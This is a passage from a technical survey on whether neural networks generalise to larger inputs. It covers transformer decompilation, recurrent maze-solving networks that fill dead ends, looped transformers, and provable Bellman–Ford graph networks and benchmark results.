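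The link between decompiling and success on longer inputs also comes partly from the test. A program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a short program is unlikely to match a network whose answers become erratic beyond 50. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly on longer inputs, and required a match only up to 50. They could then turn three of the six into programs. A readable program that matches a network on short inputs is therefore not good evidence that the network works on long ones.

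### What a sampled match can miss

A program that matches the network on 90% of random inputs could still disagree with it on every structured input of some rare kind. For instance, the program might sort consecutive integers correctly while the network does not. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of a model matched it well on familiar kinds of input but less well on unfamiliar ones. The simplified versions often did worse than the original.

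Even when the program is an exact copy of the network, people can misread it. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied transformers whose design is restricted so that they can be converted directly into Python code. One had to replace each number in a list with the number of times it occurs. It got every sampled test list right, but an automatic verifier found that it failed on a list of seven 4s. The code counted the 4s correctly but answered six, because no training example had needed the answer seven and the last step could only choose from one to six. Someone who read only the counting code would have thought the program was correct.

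The lists had one to seven numbers drawn from six symbols, so Lee, Oozeer and Quirke could test all 335,922 possible lists. A second network with the same design got 42 wrong. After they added training examples with counts of six and seven, five new networks got every list right. This proves that those networks are correct on lists of up to seven numbers, but it doesn't show whether they are correct on lists of eight.

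### From explanations to proofs

Understanding how a network works can make a proof of its performance much shorter than one that tries every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copy what they attend to.

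Since attention computes an average, it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers. To cover 20, 30, 50, 10, for example, one can check lists made from 50, 10 and 20 and lists made from 50, 10 and 30, always with 10 in last place. If the network gets all of those right, it must also get the original list right. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst about everything it leaves out:

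| Method of proof | Proven minimum accuracy, average over networks | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million lists | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Best of the shorter proofs listed | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is that small unexplained errors add up. The errors may mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them lowering accuracy unless someone can show why they don't. In some of the short proofs, this reduced the guaranteed accuracy to almost zero.

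Each proof also covers only one input size. The explanation itself suggests why the method would fail on longer lists. A factor of 3.4 is just enough for lists of four, where the largest number may have to outweigh three copies of the next one down. In a list with one 20 and nine 19s, the 20 would get only about 28% of the attention, so the network would probably answer 19. (These networks have position vectors for only four places, so they couldn't take a longer list anyway.)

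Proofs that cover every length do exist for programs. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that has powerful checking tools. A count becomes a running total that depends on its value one position earlier, so a tool can try to prove by induction that a property holds at every position. For example, it can prove that two programs accept exactly the same strings. No tool can do this for every pair of C-RASP programs, but on the paper's benchmarks, finding a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total.

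In principle, one could decompile a network into a program and then verify the program at all lengths. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that a restricted part of D-RASP expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP. But verifying the program would not show that the network agrees with it at every length. So far, the evidence for that is that the two match on random inputs of up to 150 tokens.

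### Larger models

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues did not try to decompile large language models, and they doubt that a short program could describe a whole one. Such models might still contain small programs for particular tasks. For instance, induction heads copy text in much the same way as one of the programs the researchers extracted. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that formal guarantees based on explanations are still limited to small models, because the techniques are hard to scale.

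For larger models, researchers often train a simpler network to imitate one layer and then interpret that network's features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested these simpler networks on five open models with up to about two billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set, averaged between 0.37 and 0.79 across layers, depending on the model and the type of simpler network. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2, for example, predicted a different next word after 21% of these replacements.

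Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates when words are replaced with synonyms. Special training reduced the limit for one GPT-2 layer by about 90%. But these proofs treat each layer separately and cover only small changes to a given sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves statements about attention for inputs close to a given one. Neither kind of proof covers much longer inputs.

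It may be easier to tell whether two networks use the same method than to describe the method. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test for a shared method by changing parts of each network that don't affect its answers and comparing the internal activity of the resulting versions. They tried this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and a similarity score distinguished them.

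They then tested language models on completing sentences with the right person's name. Models from the Pythia family, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, were much more similar to one another than to GPT-2 models, which agrees with earlier studies of their mechanisms. If a small model and a large one use the same method, researchers could study the small one instead. But they would have to check this for each pair, since the sorting networks learned different methods even though only their starting weights differed.

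## Larger mazes solved by repeating a network block

A larger maze takes more steps to solve, but most networks have a fixed number of layers and so do the same amount of work on every input. A network can instead apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Because each repetition uses the same weights, the network can train with 30 repetitions on small mazes and then run for 3,000 on a large one. Such networks have solved mazes far larger than any in training, but they fail on some mazes of the training size.

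### How far information can travel

The mazes are images with black walls, white corridors, a green start and a red goal. The network must mark every pixel on the path from start to goal. Its layers are convolutions with 3×3 filters, so each layer computes a pixel's new values from that pixel and its eight neighbours. Information therefore moves at most one pixel per layer. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues calculate in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) that information needs eight layers to cross a 9×9 maze and 12 to cross a 13×13 one. In a 99×99 maze, a 30-layer network can't detect whether a corridor leads to a goal 50 cells away, whatever its weights.

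A network needs more layers than it takes to reach across the maze, though. In the same experiments, accuracy on 9×9 mazes kept rising beyond 20 layers. Corridors wind, so the path can be much longer than the maze is wide. A 9×9 maze has 5×5 rooms with a wall or an opening between neighbours, and its path can be up to 49 cells long. At 99×99, the limit is 4,999 cells. A procedure that follows corridors one cell at a time can therefore need many more steps than the maze's width suggests.

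### From 13×13 mazes to 801×801

The first results, in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), were modest. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested them on 13×13 mazes, counting an answer as correct only if every pixel was right. Networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes, and five more repetitions at test time raised this to over 70%. But too many repetitions could spoil a correct answer, a problem now called overthinking, so the researchers used the output from the repetition with the highest confidence.

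*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) made two changes. First, it fed the maze into the block at every repetition, so that the maze was always available to the network. If x is the maze and sⱼ is the network's internal state after j repetitions, then sⱼ = r(sⱼ₋₁, x), where r is the repeated block. A few final layers turn the last state into an answer.

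Second, they added a progressive training loss. The program runs the block for a random number of repetitions without training it, then trains it to produce the solution over another random number of repetitions. The network therefore learns to improve partial solutions and can't rely on a count of the repetitions so far. For mazes, the progressive loss was weighted at only 1%, and the ordinary loss, computed with 30 repetitions, at 99%.

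| Network trained on 9×9 mazes | Solved at 13×13 | Solved at 59×59 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, no repetition | 38% | 0% |
| Repeated block | 86% | 0% |
| Repeated block, maze fed in each time | 99.9% | 83% |
| The same, with progressive training | 99.9% | 97% |

These figures are averages over several networks, each at its best number of repetitions. They exclude networks that solved less than 99% of the training mazes, which removed one in five of those that received the maze again at every repetition. The fixed-depth networks had over 120 layers, enough to reach across a 59×59 maze, so they must have failed for a reason other than limited reach.

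The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. One network solved an 801×801 maze after 20,000 repetitions, the equivalent of about 100,000 layers.

These networks could also recover from disruption. After 50 repetitions on a 13×13 maze, Bansal and colleagues replaced the internal state with zeros or with the state from a different maze. The networks solved the original maze again almost every time, whereas networks that saw the maze only at the beginning never recovered when given the state from another maze.

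### Changing the maze but not its size

Besides coming in a small range of shapes, all these mazes lacked loops, so there was only one route between any two cells, and the start was always at a dead end. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) separately changed whether the mazes had loops and where they started.

They tested Bansal and colleagues' best network alongside PI-Net, an implicit network by Cem Anil and colleagues. An implicit network uses a numerical solver to look for a state u that its block leaves unchanged, so that u = r(u, x), rather than running the block a set number of times. The final layers read the answer from u.

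On the familiar kind of maze, the repeated-block network solved all 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99 with 3,000 repetitions. A true failure rate of up to about 3% at any one size could have gone unnoticed. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but declined beyond 59×59. Its results also depended on how much memory the solver could use. With what was apparently the original memory setting, it failed on every 49×49 maze, so failure on a large input isn't necessarily caused by the learned weights.

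When the start could have several neighbouring open cells, accuracy at 9×9 fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for the repeated-block network and from 1.00 to 0.94 for PI-Net. Failures became more common as the number of open neighbours increased. The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, which suggests a fault near the start, because a fault in following corridors would cause more failures on longer paths. Many of the mistakes were in the start cell or right next to it, though some answers lacked large parts of the path.

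Loops reduced accuracy more. It dropped rapidly as the number of loops increased, and running the network beyond 30 repetitions made no difference. So the network has extremely high average accuracy on larger random mazes generated in the same way as the training mazes, but it fails on structured mazes even at the training size.

### Filling dead ends

The failures on loops are what one would expect from a method called dead-end filling. As *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes it, each round discards every cell that has only one remaining neighbour, except for the start and the goal. In this 5×5 maze, # is a wall, and the numbers give the round in which each cell disappears:

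```
S . . 4 3
# # . # 2
. . . # 1
. # # # #
. . . . G
```

The method removes the cell marked 1 first because it is a dead end. The cell above it then becomes a dead end and is removed next, and this continues back to the junction. After four rounds, every cell between S and G has two neighbours, so the method stops, leaving only the path.

Dead-end filling solves every maze without loops, whatever its size. Any remaining side branch ends in a cell with only one neighbour, which the method fills, so it can stop only when no side branches remain.

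Opening the wall to the left of the cell marked 1 makes the corridor on the right part of a loop. Every cell in the corridor then has at least two neighbours, so the method discards nothing. Its answer contains both ways round the loop, although one is much shorter.

Bansal and colleagues' network makes the same mistake. Knutson and colleagues ran both the network and dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with different numbers of loops and with the start at a dead end. The two outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including some that both got wrong. The shared errors are stronger evidence than the shared correct answers that the network works like dead-end filling, because any correct method gives the same answer on a maze without loops.

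The blog post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* plots the network's output over 40 repetitions on a 33×33 maze, after retraining it on 9×9 mazes. The network seemed to rule out dead ends first and then work back along the corridors, stopping at each junction until only one branch remained. This is an interpretation of one maze, but *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes a similar pattern in another repeated-block network on a 61×61 maze. The post suggests that training for a random number of repetitions favours fast methods. Dead-end filling is fast because it works on all parts of the maze at once.

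However, the network doesn't exactly follow dead-end filling. Dead-end filling never discards the start, so the number of neighbours the start has doesn't matter, and it would solve all the loop-free 9×9 mazes on which the network scored 0.72. In training, the start always had exactly one neighbour, so a rule that works only for such starts fits the training mazes just as well. Marcus's networks similarly fitted even numbers without learning to copy a final 1.

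### Training on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that sometimes had loops. They started with a loop-free maze and opened each remaining wall between two rooms with a small probability p. A 9×9 maze has 16 such walls, so at p = 0.01 only about 15% of the training mazes contained a loop. Even that small share greatly improved accuracy across their test mazes, especially for the repeated-block design.

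The new networks solved more kinds of maze but did worse on mazes larger than those they were trained on. The repeated-block network trained only on loop-free mazes had solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly, but this ability declined as p increased. Knutson and colleagues couldn't match the new networks' answers to any known algorithm. They suggest that the original network may have learned the simplest algorithm that fitted its training data. Dead-end filling no longer works once a maze has a few loops, and the network then needs some way to compare route lengths.

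Larger mazes are also harder because they can contain more loops. A 99×99 maze has 2,401 walls between rooms, so at p = 0.01 it contains about 24 loops, while most training mazes contain none. A network could handle one loop well and still fail when there are many.

The variety of the training data mattered more than the choice between a repeated block and an implicit network. The retraining varied only the loops in the mazes, so it doesn't show whether more varied start positions would have fixed the other failure.

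### Fixed points and cycles

Once dead-end filling has found the path, further steps change nothing. Bansal and colleagues thought their network did much the same, because its state appeared to settle at a fixed point, which further repetitions leave unchanged. This would explain why running it for longer did no harm.

Knutson and colleagues found that the state usually doesn't settle. They recorded repetitions 3,001 to 3,400 on 100 mazes at each of several sizes. At 9×9, the state reached a fixed point on 15 mazes and alternated between two points on 79. At 39×39, it alternated on all 100. On a few mazes, it jumped back and forth between two closed loops of states. PI-Net reached a fixed point every time.

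The repeated-block network solved all the mazes without settling, whereas PI-Net settled on every 69×69 maze but still got some wrong. A network could be right without settling if, for example, its state had two parts, one holding the answer and the other a switch that flips at every repetition. The state would never stop changing, but the final layers would read only the answer. The network is correct as long as every state in the cycle gives the right path.

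Cycles matter for deciding when to stop the computation. A common rule is to stop once the state changes by less than some small amount, but a state that alternates between two points never meets that condition.

### Chains of facts in looped transformers

Looped transformers apply the same idea to text by repeating a few transformer layers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested them on questions where each lookup depends on the previous one. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer may store the fact about Lennon's spouse only in its early layers, which the computation has already passed by the time it identifies Lennon. A looped transformer runs those layers again in the next repetition.

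The experiments used invented facts about 200 entities and ten relations, and the model had to give the final answer without writing out any steps. After training on chains of up to 12 lookups, a model trained with six repetitions of the block could handle chains of up to 14, and one trained with eight could handle up to 19. Both needed extra repetitions at test time. A model trained with between two and eight repetitions, varied during training, also reached 19 lookups.

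That is a much smaller extension than in the mazes, and overthinking limits it. As repetitions continued, the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer rose to a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so they had less margin to lose. Kohli and colleagues found that feeding the input in at every repetition, which had worked well for mazes, didn't solve the problem.

### Errors that nothing repairs

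In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), Liang, Jin and Pan examined the internal workings of two kinds of looped transformer trained on up to 11 lookups. One receives the input again at each repetition and runs for as many repetitions as the input has tokens. It stores the current entity at a marker at the end of the input, while its attention moves forward by one relation per repetition. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at the marker with one from another example, the model applied the next relation in its original input to the other example's entity. This happened in 95% of cases at the 14th lookup, so the model reuses the same step beyond the training size.

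The step stops working when the state it acts on deteriorates. On 30-token inputs, the model got only 5.5% of lookups 12 to 19 right. When Liang and colleagues replaced the marker's state with the one from a 20-token version of the same chain, accuracy on the next lookup rose to 83.6%.

The other kind of design, from Kohli and colleagues, receives the input only once and passes entities from one position to the next. A stored entity can become less useful for later lookups as the block repeats. After extra repetitions, the researchers could still read one early entity from the state in 96.9% of cases, but the model's score for the next lookup had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04.

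Neither model reliably corrected its mistakes, so even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long chain, as it does with close carries in long sums. The models' state also gets worse with length, so the chance of an error probably rises along the chain, making accuracy fall faster than it would at a constant error rate.

The maze networks could recover even after losing their whole state. Access to the input can't fully explain this, because the first of these transformers also has it. The training may matter, since the maze networks were trained to continue from their own intermediate results. The task probably matters too, because dead-end filling can restart from the maze at any time, while a model that has overwritten the last correct entity in a chain would have to go back to the beginning and have enough repetitions left to finish.

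Some long chains of calculation don't require every step. In another task, the model starts with a number, then repeatedly multiplies it by the next number in the input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the last two multipliers are 10 and 5, any earlier value s becomes 5 × (10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6, which always leaves a remainder of 6, so the model can ignore everything before those two steps. With a prime divisor, the result always depends on the earlier value unless a multiplier is zero.

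The first kind of transformer succeeded on longer chains for all five composite divisors tested, but for only one of the three primes. When the divisor was 50, it answered correctly even though Liang and colleagues found only weak traces of the early intermediate values.

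## Shortest paths in larger graphs

Training on a few tiny graphs is provably enough to make a network approximate the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm on graphs of any size. The proof requires a network whose steps resemble the algorithm's, and it covers only a fixed number of steps. Other networks now score well on thirty textbook algorithms on inputs four times the training size, but the standard test for Bellman–Ford also needs only a few steps.

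### Bellman–Ford on four nodes

Suppose roads connect four towns, with lengths S–A 4, S–B 1, A–B 2, A–C 1 and B–C 5, and we want every town's shortest distance from S. Bellman–Ford starts with 0 for S and a large number, here 100, for the others. In each round, for each town, it adds every neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting road. The town's new distance is the smallest of these totals, or its old distance if that is smaller.

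| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, the totals for A are 0 + 4 through S, 1 + 2 through B and 100 + 1 through C, so A's distance drops from 4 to 3. This lowers C's distance in round 3. After k rounds, each finished number is the length of the shortest route that uses at most k roads. A shortest route never needs to visit a town twice, so n towns take at most n − 1 rounds.

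### A network with the same steps

The graph network in the first section adds up what it computes from a node's neighbours. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies one that takes the minimum instead. The new state of node v is f(min g(hᵤ, w), hᵥ), where hᵤ is the state of node u, w is the weight of the edge between u and v, and f and g are small networks adjusted by training. The minimum is taken over v's neighbours and v itself.

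| Bellman–Ford | Graph network |
|---|---|
| Start with 0 at the source and a large number elsewhere | Use the same numbers as the initial states |
| Add a neighbour's distance to the edge weight | Apply g to the neighbour's state and the edge weight |
| Take the smallest result, counting the node's own distance | Take the minimum, counting the node's own state |
| Store it as the new distance | Apply f to get the new state |
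| Begin the next round | Apply the next layer |

The network only has to learn that g should add its two inputs and f should pass the minimum on unchanged. Researchers call this way of choosing an architecture algorithmic alignment. Earlier work had suggested that it helps networks generalise, but gave no guarantee for larger graphs.

### Eight tiny training graphs

Alignment alone doesn't determine what the network computes. In the simplest model that Nerem and colleagues analyse, the new distance is r · min(p·d + q·w + b) + c, where d is a neighbour's distance, w is the weight of the edge from that neighbour, and p, q, r, b and c are learned. The model replaces negative values with zero, both before and after taking the minimum. It matches Bellman–Ford whenever rp = 1, rq = 1 and rb + c = 0, so p = q = 2 with r = 0.5 works as well as p = q = r = 1.

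Eight training graphs are enough to force these conditions. Four have a single edge. The source's distance is 0, so the right answer is the edge weight, and these examples fix rq and the constant rb + c. The other four are two-edge paths in which the middle node already has its correct distance and the second edge has weight 0. The right answer for the last node is then the middle node's distance, which fixes rp. Two examples of each kind would determine a straight line, but replacing negative values with zero puts bends in the function, and the additional examples account for these bends.

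Nerem and colleagues proved that if the model's error is below ε/20 at every node of these eight graphs, then on any graph its new distance differs from the correct one, d, by at most εd + ε. With ε = 0.01, a distance of 50 is off by at most 0.51. The graph can have any number of nodes, as long as its edge weights add up to less than the large starting number. No program can calculate a safe training length for every rule a transformer might learn, but here the target is one known algorithm and training has to set only five numbers.

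### Counting the non-zero weights

A realistic network has thousands of weights, and many settings of them fit a few small graphs. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a small penalty η to the training objective for every nonzero weight. The proof for the full network relies on counting the weights the network needs.

A network with two layers, one for each of two rounds of Bellman–Ford, can carry out both rounds exactly with ten non-zero weights if every f and g also has two layers. With fewer, it can't fit the training graphs. Each of the four layers in the two f's needs at least one non-zero weight, because a layer without any passes on no information about its input. The same holds for the four layers in the two g's, and the first layer of each g needs a second non-zero weight because it takes both a distance and an edge weight as input.

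The lowest possible value of the objective is therefore 10η. A network whose objective is less than η above this minimum can't have an eleventh non-zero weight. With ten weights in these places, each round reduces to multiplying the inputs by constants, adding them and taking the minimum. The training paths then force the constants close to their correct values, much as in the five-number model.

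If the objective is within ε of its minimum, the network computes all two-round distances with a relative error of at most Mε, where M is the number of nodes that count toward the training error. The theorem also requires ε < η < 1/(20M), so the error is less than 5% on graphs of any size. The general theorem has the same form for K rounds.

The lowest possible value of this training objective is known, so we can compare it with the value a network has reached. Unlike the error on short sums, this comparison can show that the network works on larger inputs.

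Counting non-zero weights wouldn't identify the correct solution for every task, though. The toy model of the mean multiplies a sum by a + b/n. Its correct solution, a = 0 and b = 1, has one non-zero weight, but so does the faulty solution, a = 0.1 and b = 0.

### From the theorem to training

Gradient descent can't minimize the number of non-zero weights directly, because a tiny change to a non-zero weight doesn't change that number. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced the count with an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all weights. They trained a network with 64 hidden units in each f and g on two rounds of Bellman–Ford, using the theorem's graphs and eight other short paths. They report that the trained network met the theorem's condition.

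On 200 test graphs, including complete graphs of up to 200 nodes, the final test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They also tested sparse random graphs with about five neighbours per node, and ran each network three times in a row to get six rounds:

| Nodes | Two rounds, no penalty | Two rounds, L1 penalty | Six rounds, no penalty | Six rounds, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
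| 100 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Even without the penalty, the two-round error barely depends on the number of nodes, because a node's two-round distance depends only on nodes within two edges of it, and in these graphs that neighbourhood stays about the same size as the graph grows. The penalty matters more when the network has to use its own output as input.

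In a sparse graph of 1,000 nodes like these, only about 30 nodes lie within two edges of the source, so two rounds leave the others at the large starting number. Running the network repeatedly extends its reach, but a long chain of nodes needs many more than three passes, and small errors can build up. If each pass made all distances 0.4% too long, the computed length of a chain of 1,000 equal edges would be about three times its true length after the 500 passes it needs.

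The result also depends heavily on design choices made before training. The designers built the minimum operation into the network and chose the training graphs by working out which examples would expose each wrong parameter setting. Someone who knows Bellman–Ford well enough to do this doesn't need a network to compute shortest paths. The theorem is more useful for showing that such a guarantee is possible, and perhaps for building a shortest-path component into a larger network.

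### Which other algorithms the proof reaches

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to other algorithms. The argument uses a measure of how much two nodes' surroundings differ, whatever the sizes of the graphs. Suppose that every possible input is close to one of finitely many training examples, and that neither the algorithm's answer nor the network's changes much between close inputs. Then a network that fits the training examples is nearly right on all other inputs. A penalty during training limits how quickly the network's answer can change as the input changes.

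The argument covers networks that take a minimum, a maximum or an average over neighbours, including those that run a fixed number of rounds of Bellman–Ford or of PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links. Fixing the number of rounds restricts PageRank much less. Each round sets a page's score to 1 − ξ plus ξ times the average score of its neighbours, where ξ is below 1. After K rounds, the error is at most ξᴷ in a graph of any size. With ξ = 0.85, 29 rounds bring it below 1%.

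It also covers some problems that can be rewritten as shortest-path problems, such as the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose items with given weights and values to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit. The rewritten graph has a node for each combination of the number of items considered and the total weight so far. The network needs one round per item, so the guarantee extends to larger weight limits but not to more items.

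A standard graph network can't compute shortest paths unless the source node is marked. On a ring with equal edge lengths, for example, all nodes receive the same information in every round, so they all give the same answer. In tests on graphs of 1,024 nodes, the error was between 0.82 and 0.99 without a marked source and below 0.004 with one. Computing the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the lightest set of edges that connects all nodes, requires an even stronger design, which in effect marks each node in turn.

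Counting a node's neighbours is a different kind of exception. A network that adds up messages can do it easily, but the count grows without limit as complete graphs get larger, so no finite set of training graphs includes one close to each of them. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, though Wittig and colleagues don't prove that training must fail.

For Bellman–Ford itself, they need only K + 1 training paths for K rounds, and their penalty is a weighted L1 sum that gradient descent can use directly. The test error stayed at about 0.003 at every size from 64 to 1,024 nodes, compared with 0.005 to 0.006 for an ordinary L1 penalty. However, the theorem requires exactly K layers, and the penalty strength and the edge weights in the training paths both grow exponentially with K. Like Nerem and colleagues, they prove a result that holds once the objective is low enough, and leave open whether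 gradient descent will make it that low.

### Ten connections out of 18,240

If the theory is right, a network trained this way should contain a very small part, known as a circuit, that performs the whole computation. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training of Nerem and colleagues and then looked for this circuit. Its method compares the network's activity on normal graphs with its activity on corrupted ones, in which all edge weights are zero and the starting distances are swapped. It uses this comparison to estimate how much each connection matters, then assembles complete paths from input to output out of the most important connections.

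The circuit had ten of the network's 18,240 connections, and ten is the number the proof predicts. On its own, it had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the whole network's 0.0578. Without the circuit, the network's error rose to about 21,871. Four other random starts gave circuits that work the same way but use different neurons.

The full network already worked well on larger graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final ten connections didn't work by themselves until about 3,000. In between, the circuit it needed shrank from 73 connections to 31 and then to ten. The network relied on the extra connections at first, and the L1 penalty gradually made them unnecessary. It therefore worked well on larger graphs long before it reached the simple solution that the theorem describes.

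In one variant, He and colleagues left a node's own distance out of the built-in minimum. The network learned to make that comparison by computing min(a, b) as a − max(0, a − b), and its circuit grew to 17 connections. So a network can learn to take the minimum of two numbers, though perhaps not of a whole neighbourhood.

They also trained a network to jointly compute distances and identify which nodes two rounds of breadth-first search would reach. Breadth-first search spreads outward from the source one edge at a time and ignores edge weights. The network got every reachability answer right on a test set with graphs of up to 200 nodes. But its circuit showed that it counted a node as reachable whenever 2.6463 − 0.2927 × (its internal value for the distance) was positive, without doing any search.

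This works because unreachable nodes keep their huge starting distance. It should fail if a node is one edge away but that edge is long enough to push the internal value above about 9. A graph with one very long edge is therefore a structured input for this network, though the test results gave no reason to try one.

### Thirty textbook algorithms

Most research on learned algorithms uses a broader test and offers no guarantee. The CLRS-30 benchmark, which Petar Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes thirty algorithms from a standard textbook, including sorting, string matching and graph problems. Networks usually train on inputs with up to 16 elements and are tested on inputs with 64. For shortest paths, they output the previous node on each node's route rather than its distance. Some also train on hints, the intermediate states of the algorithm.

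Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, list these scores at 64 elements, in per cent:

| Task | Triplet-GMPNN (2022) | G-ForgetNet (2024) | FloydNet (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford | 97.4 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Dijkstra's algorithm, another shortest-path method | 96.1 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| Floyd–Warshall, shortest paths between all pairs | 48.5 | 56.3 | 96.2 |
| Quickselect, finding the k-th smallest number | 0.5 | 6.3 | 80.3 |
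| Average of all 30 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 96.6 |

FloydNet applies alignment more generally. It keeps a state for every pair of nodes and updates the pair (i, k) from the pairs (i, j) and (j, k) for every possible j. Floyd–Warshall combines routes in the same way, but FloydNet has to learn how to combine them. FloydNet averaged 90.1% with a fixed training set and 96.6% with an unlimited supply of new examples. On one string-matching task, the unlimited examples raised the score from 27% to 99%. Hints helped on only a few tasks, although the networks with hints also had far fewer layers.

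Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, reached 97.0% without hints, using a separate network for each algorithm, and 97.2% with one network for all thirty. The best combination of designs averaged 98.0%, though Mohsenvand made some of the choices after seeing results.

Most of these averages count correct nodes, so they can be high even when many graphs contain an error, and one wrong step makes a route useless. At 97.4% accuracy per node, only about 18% of 64-node graphs would be entirely correct if errors were independent. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) confirms that existing methods had high node accuracy but poor whole-graph accuracy on Bellman–Ford. It also notes that a design by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, with separate parts for discrete states and for numbers, solved several of the tasks perfectly after training on intermediate steps.

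Size generalisation is also much weaker in less specialised networks. He and colleagues trained one ordinary graph network on seven of the tasks together, using graphs of up to 16 nodes. Its accuracy on Bellman–Ford fell from 93.8% at 16 nodes to 82.6% at 80, and its accuracy on Prim's algorithm for minimum spanning trees fell from 81.2% to 48.2%. *GraphBench* (2025), which covers seven graph algorithms, also found strong results overall but imperfect results on larger graphs.

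### Larger graphs and longer routes

A graph can have many more nodes without having longer routes. In the official Bellman–Ford test, the longest route in each 64-node graph has only four to seven edges, so a network that can't follow longer routes may still get a perfect score. Mohsenvand therefore tested on a map of 250 towns where the farthest town is 63 roads from the source, while routes in the training graphs had at most 15 roads.

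Three copies of the design that averaged 97.0% on the benchmark correctly predicted the previous town for only 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns. All their mistakes were on towns at least 27 roads from the source. This design carries real numbers from one repetition to the next, and its state never settled.

A second design got all 250 towns right in all three copies. It passes on only the yes-or-no results of comparisons and rebuilds its state from them at every repetition, so small errors don't build up. But it also has the rule for adding up distances built in, which is most of Bellman–Ford. Comparing the two designs shows that it helps not to carry an approximate state from one repetition to the next, but it doesn't show that a network can learn to add distances exactly.

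Training graphs can sometimes be chosen without human insight. One CLRS task is to find groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Many errors on this task involved groups with several entry points, which small random graphs rarely contain. Mohsenvand changed small graphs one edge at a time and kept those on which several trained networks gave different answers. Adding these to the training set raised accuracy from 90.0% to 97.1%, close to the 98.2% from graphs designed by hand. Like a majority vote on long sums, this method can't find a mistake that all the networks share.

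Mohsenvand examined the weights of networks trained on a simpler graph problem and proved that they are correct at every size. Given statements about who is whose parent, the network must determine whether one person is another's ancestor. A language model reads each statement, and the network chains them together. After training on up to 16 statements, it answered every test question correctly with 1,000 statements. The network uses only yes-or-no values internally, so a finite table can describe its whole behaviour. Two finite checks on each network's table proved that all 23 networks that had learned the task are correct for any number of statements, as long as the language model reads the statements correctly and nobody is their own ancestor.

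## Sets, graphs and point clouds of growing size

A larger graph can contain longer routes, which makes shortest paths harder to find. In other tasks, a larger input is only a finer sample of the same thing. A laser scanner might record 500 points from the surface of a chair, or 50,000. A network that recognises the chair from 500 points should give almost the same answer for 50,000. Levin and colleagues worked out conditions under which a network behaves this way. The conditions depend on which small and large inputs count as the same, and this differs between tasks.

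### Duplicating and padding

One way to enlarge the list (1, 3) is to duplicate each entry. Another is to pad the list with zeros.

| List | Mean | Sum | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 3, 3) | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| (1, 3, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 3 |

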